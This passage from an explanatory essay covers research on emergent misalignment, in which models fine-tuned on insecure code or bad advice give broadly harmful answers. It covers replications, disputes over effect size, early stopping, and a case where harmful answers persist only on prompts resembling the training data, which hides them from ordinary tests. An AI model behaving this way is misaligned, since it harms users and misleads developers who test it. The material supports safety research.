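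In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The researchers suspect that the effect depended on the intention the code implied, since the flawed code alone wasn't enough to produce it. A programmer who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model may have learned to behave like that kind of character.

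Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported that experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result. The team reproduced it with other narrow sets of harmful examples, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made four models from OpenAI and Alibaba less aligned.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers chose the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, not 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters.

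This seems to conflict with the results from very small models, but the training data differed. Turner and colleagues used bad advice, which seems to cause more misalignment than code does. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful advice with the same content rewritten as code, and insecure code with the same content written as advice. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment. The test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks, so training on bad advice carries over to them more easily.

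Li and colleagues could predict which questions would get harmful answers by measuring, before the extra training, how similarly the model represented each question and the training examples. Less similar questions got less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between dissimilarity and harm (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. Still, the harm decreased gradually with dissimilarity, which is hard to explain if the training had simply switched the model to an evil personality.

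Developers may be able to prevent much of the effect by stopping training early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's work, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, before its other answers got measurably worse. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early kept at least 90% of the skill without a statistically significant change in alignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would help, because in the model they studied the coding skill kept improving after the harmful answers began.

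Repairing a model afterwards is less reliable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. Harmful answers to the ordinary questions fell to 0.1%, but the model still gave some when the prompt resembled the original coding data. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have thought the problem was gone.

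The experiment tested how models behave, so it doesn't show whether their abilities come from one compact method. It does show that training on a narrow task doesn't guarantee a narrow system. AlphaZero's chess network, if trained to play bad moves, would play bad chess and do nothing else. GPT-4o already had a lot of knowledge about people, crime and medicine, and training it on code changed how it used that knowledge.

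### Harm without a verdict on intelligence

People often treat whether a system is intelligent and whether it is dangerous as the same question. They may dismiss a risk because the system is "only a function", or assume that any system capable of serious harm must have a mind.

A waterworks might use a table of 1,000 entries, one for each possible sensor reading, to decide how much chlorine to add. If somebody typed one entry with two extra zeros, the pump would add a hundred times too much chlorine whenever that reading occurred. Nobody would call the table intelligent, and Block would give it the same status as his toaster, but it could still poison a town. To prevent that, an engineer needs to know what the table controls, whether anything limits the pump, how quickly someone would notice and who could switch it off, and a theory of intelligence would not help with any of these questions.

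A narrow system can also do harm by helping someone who intends harm. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one commenter observed that a program that could only design viruses would become dangerous once a person used it, because the person already has general intelligence and would gain the one skill they lacked.

Breadth affects what safety work has to cover. The engineer can check all 1,000 entries in the table, or fit a valve that caps the dose even if an entry is wrong. Nobody can list everything that a language model might do with access to e-mail, a bank account and a programming tool. Researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code found behaviour they had not anticipated, even though the model had far less access. A model's developers need to find out how it behaves on unfamiliar tasks, what it can access, and whether they can stop it. People who agree on these points can take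 the same precautions even if they disagree about whether the model is intelligent.
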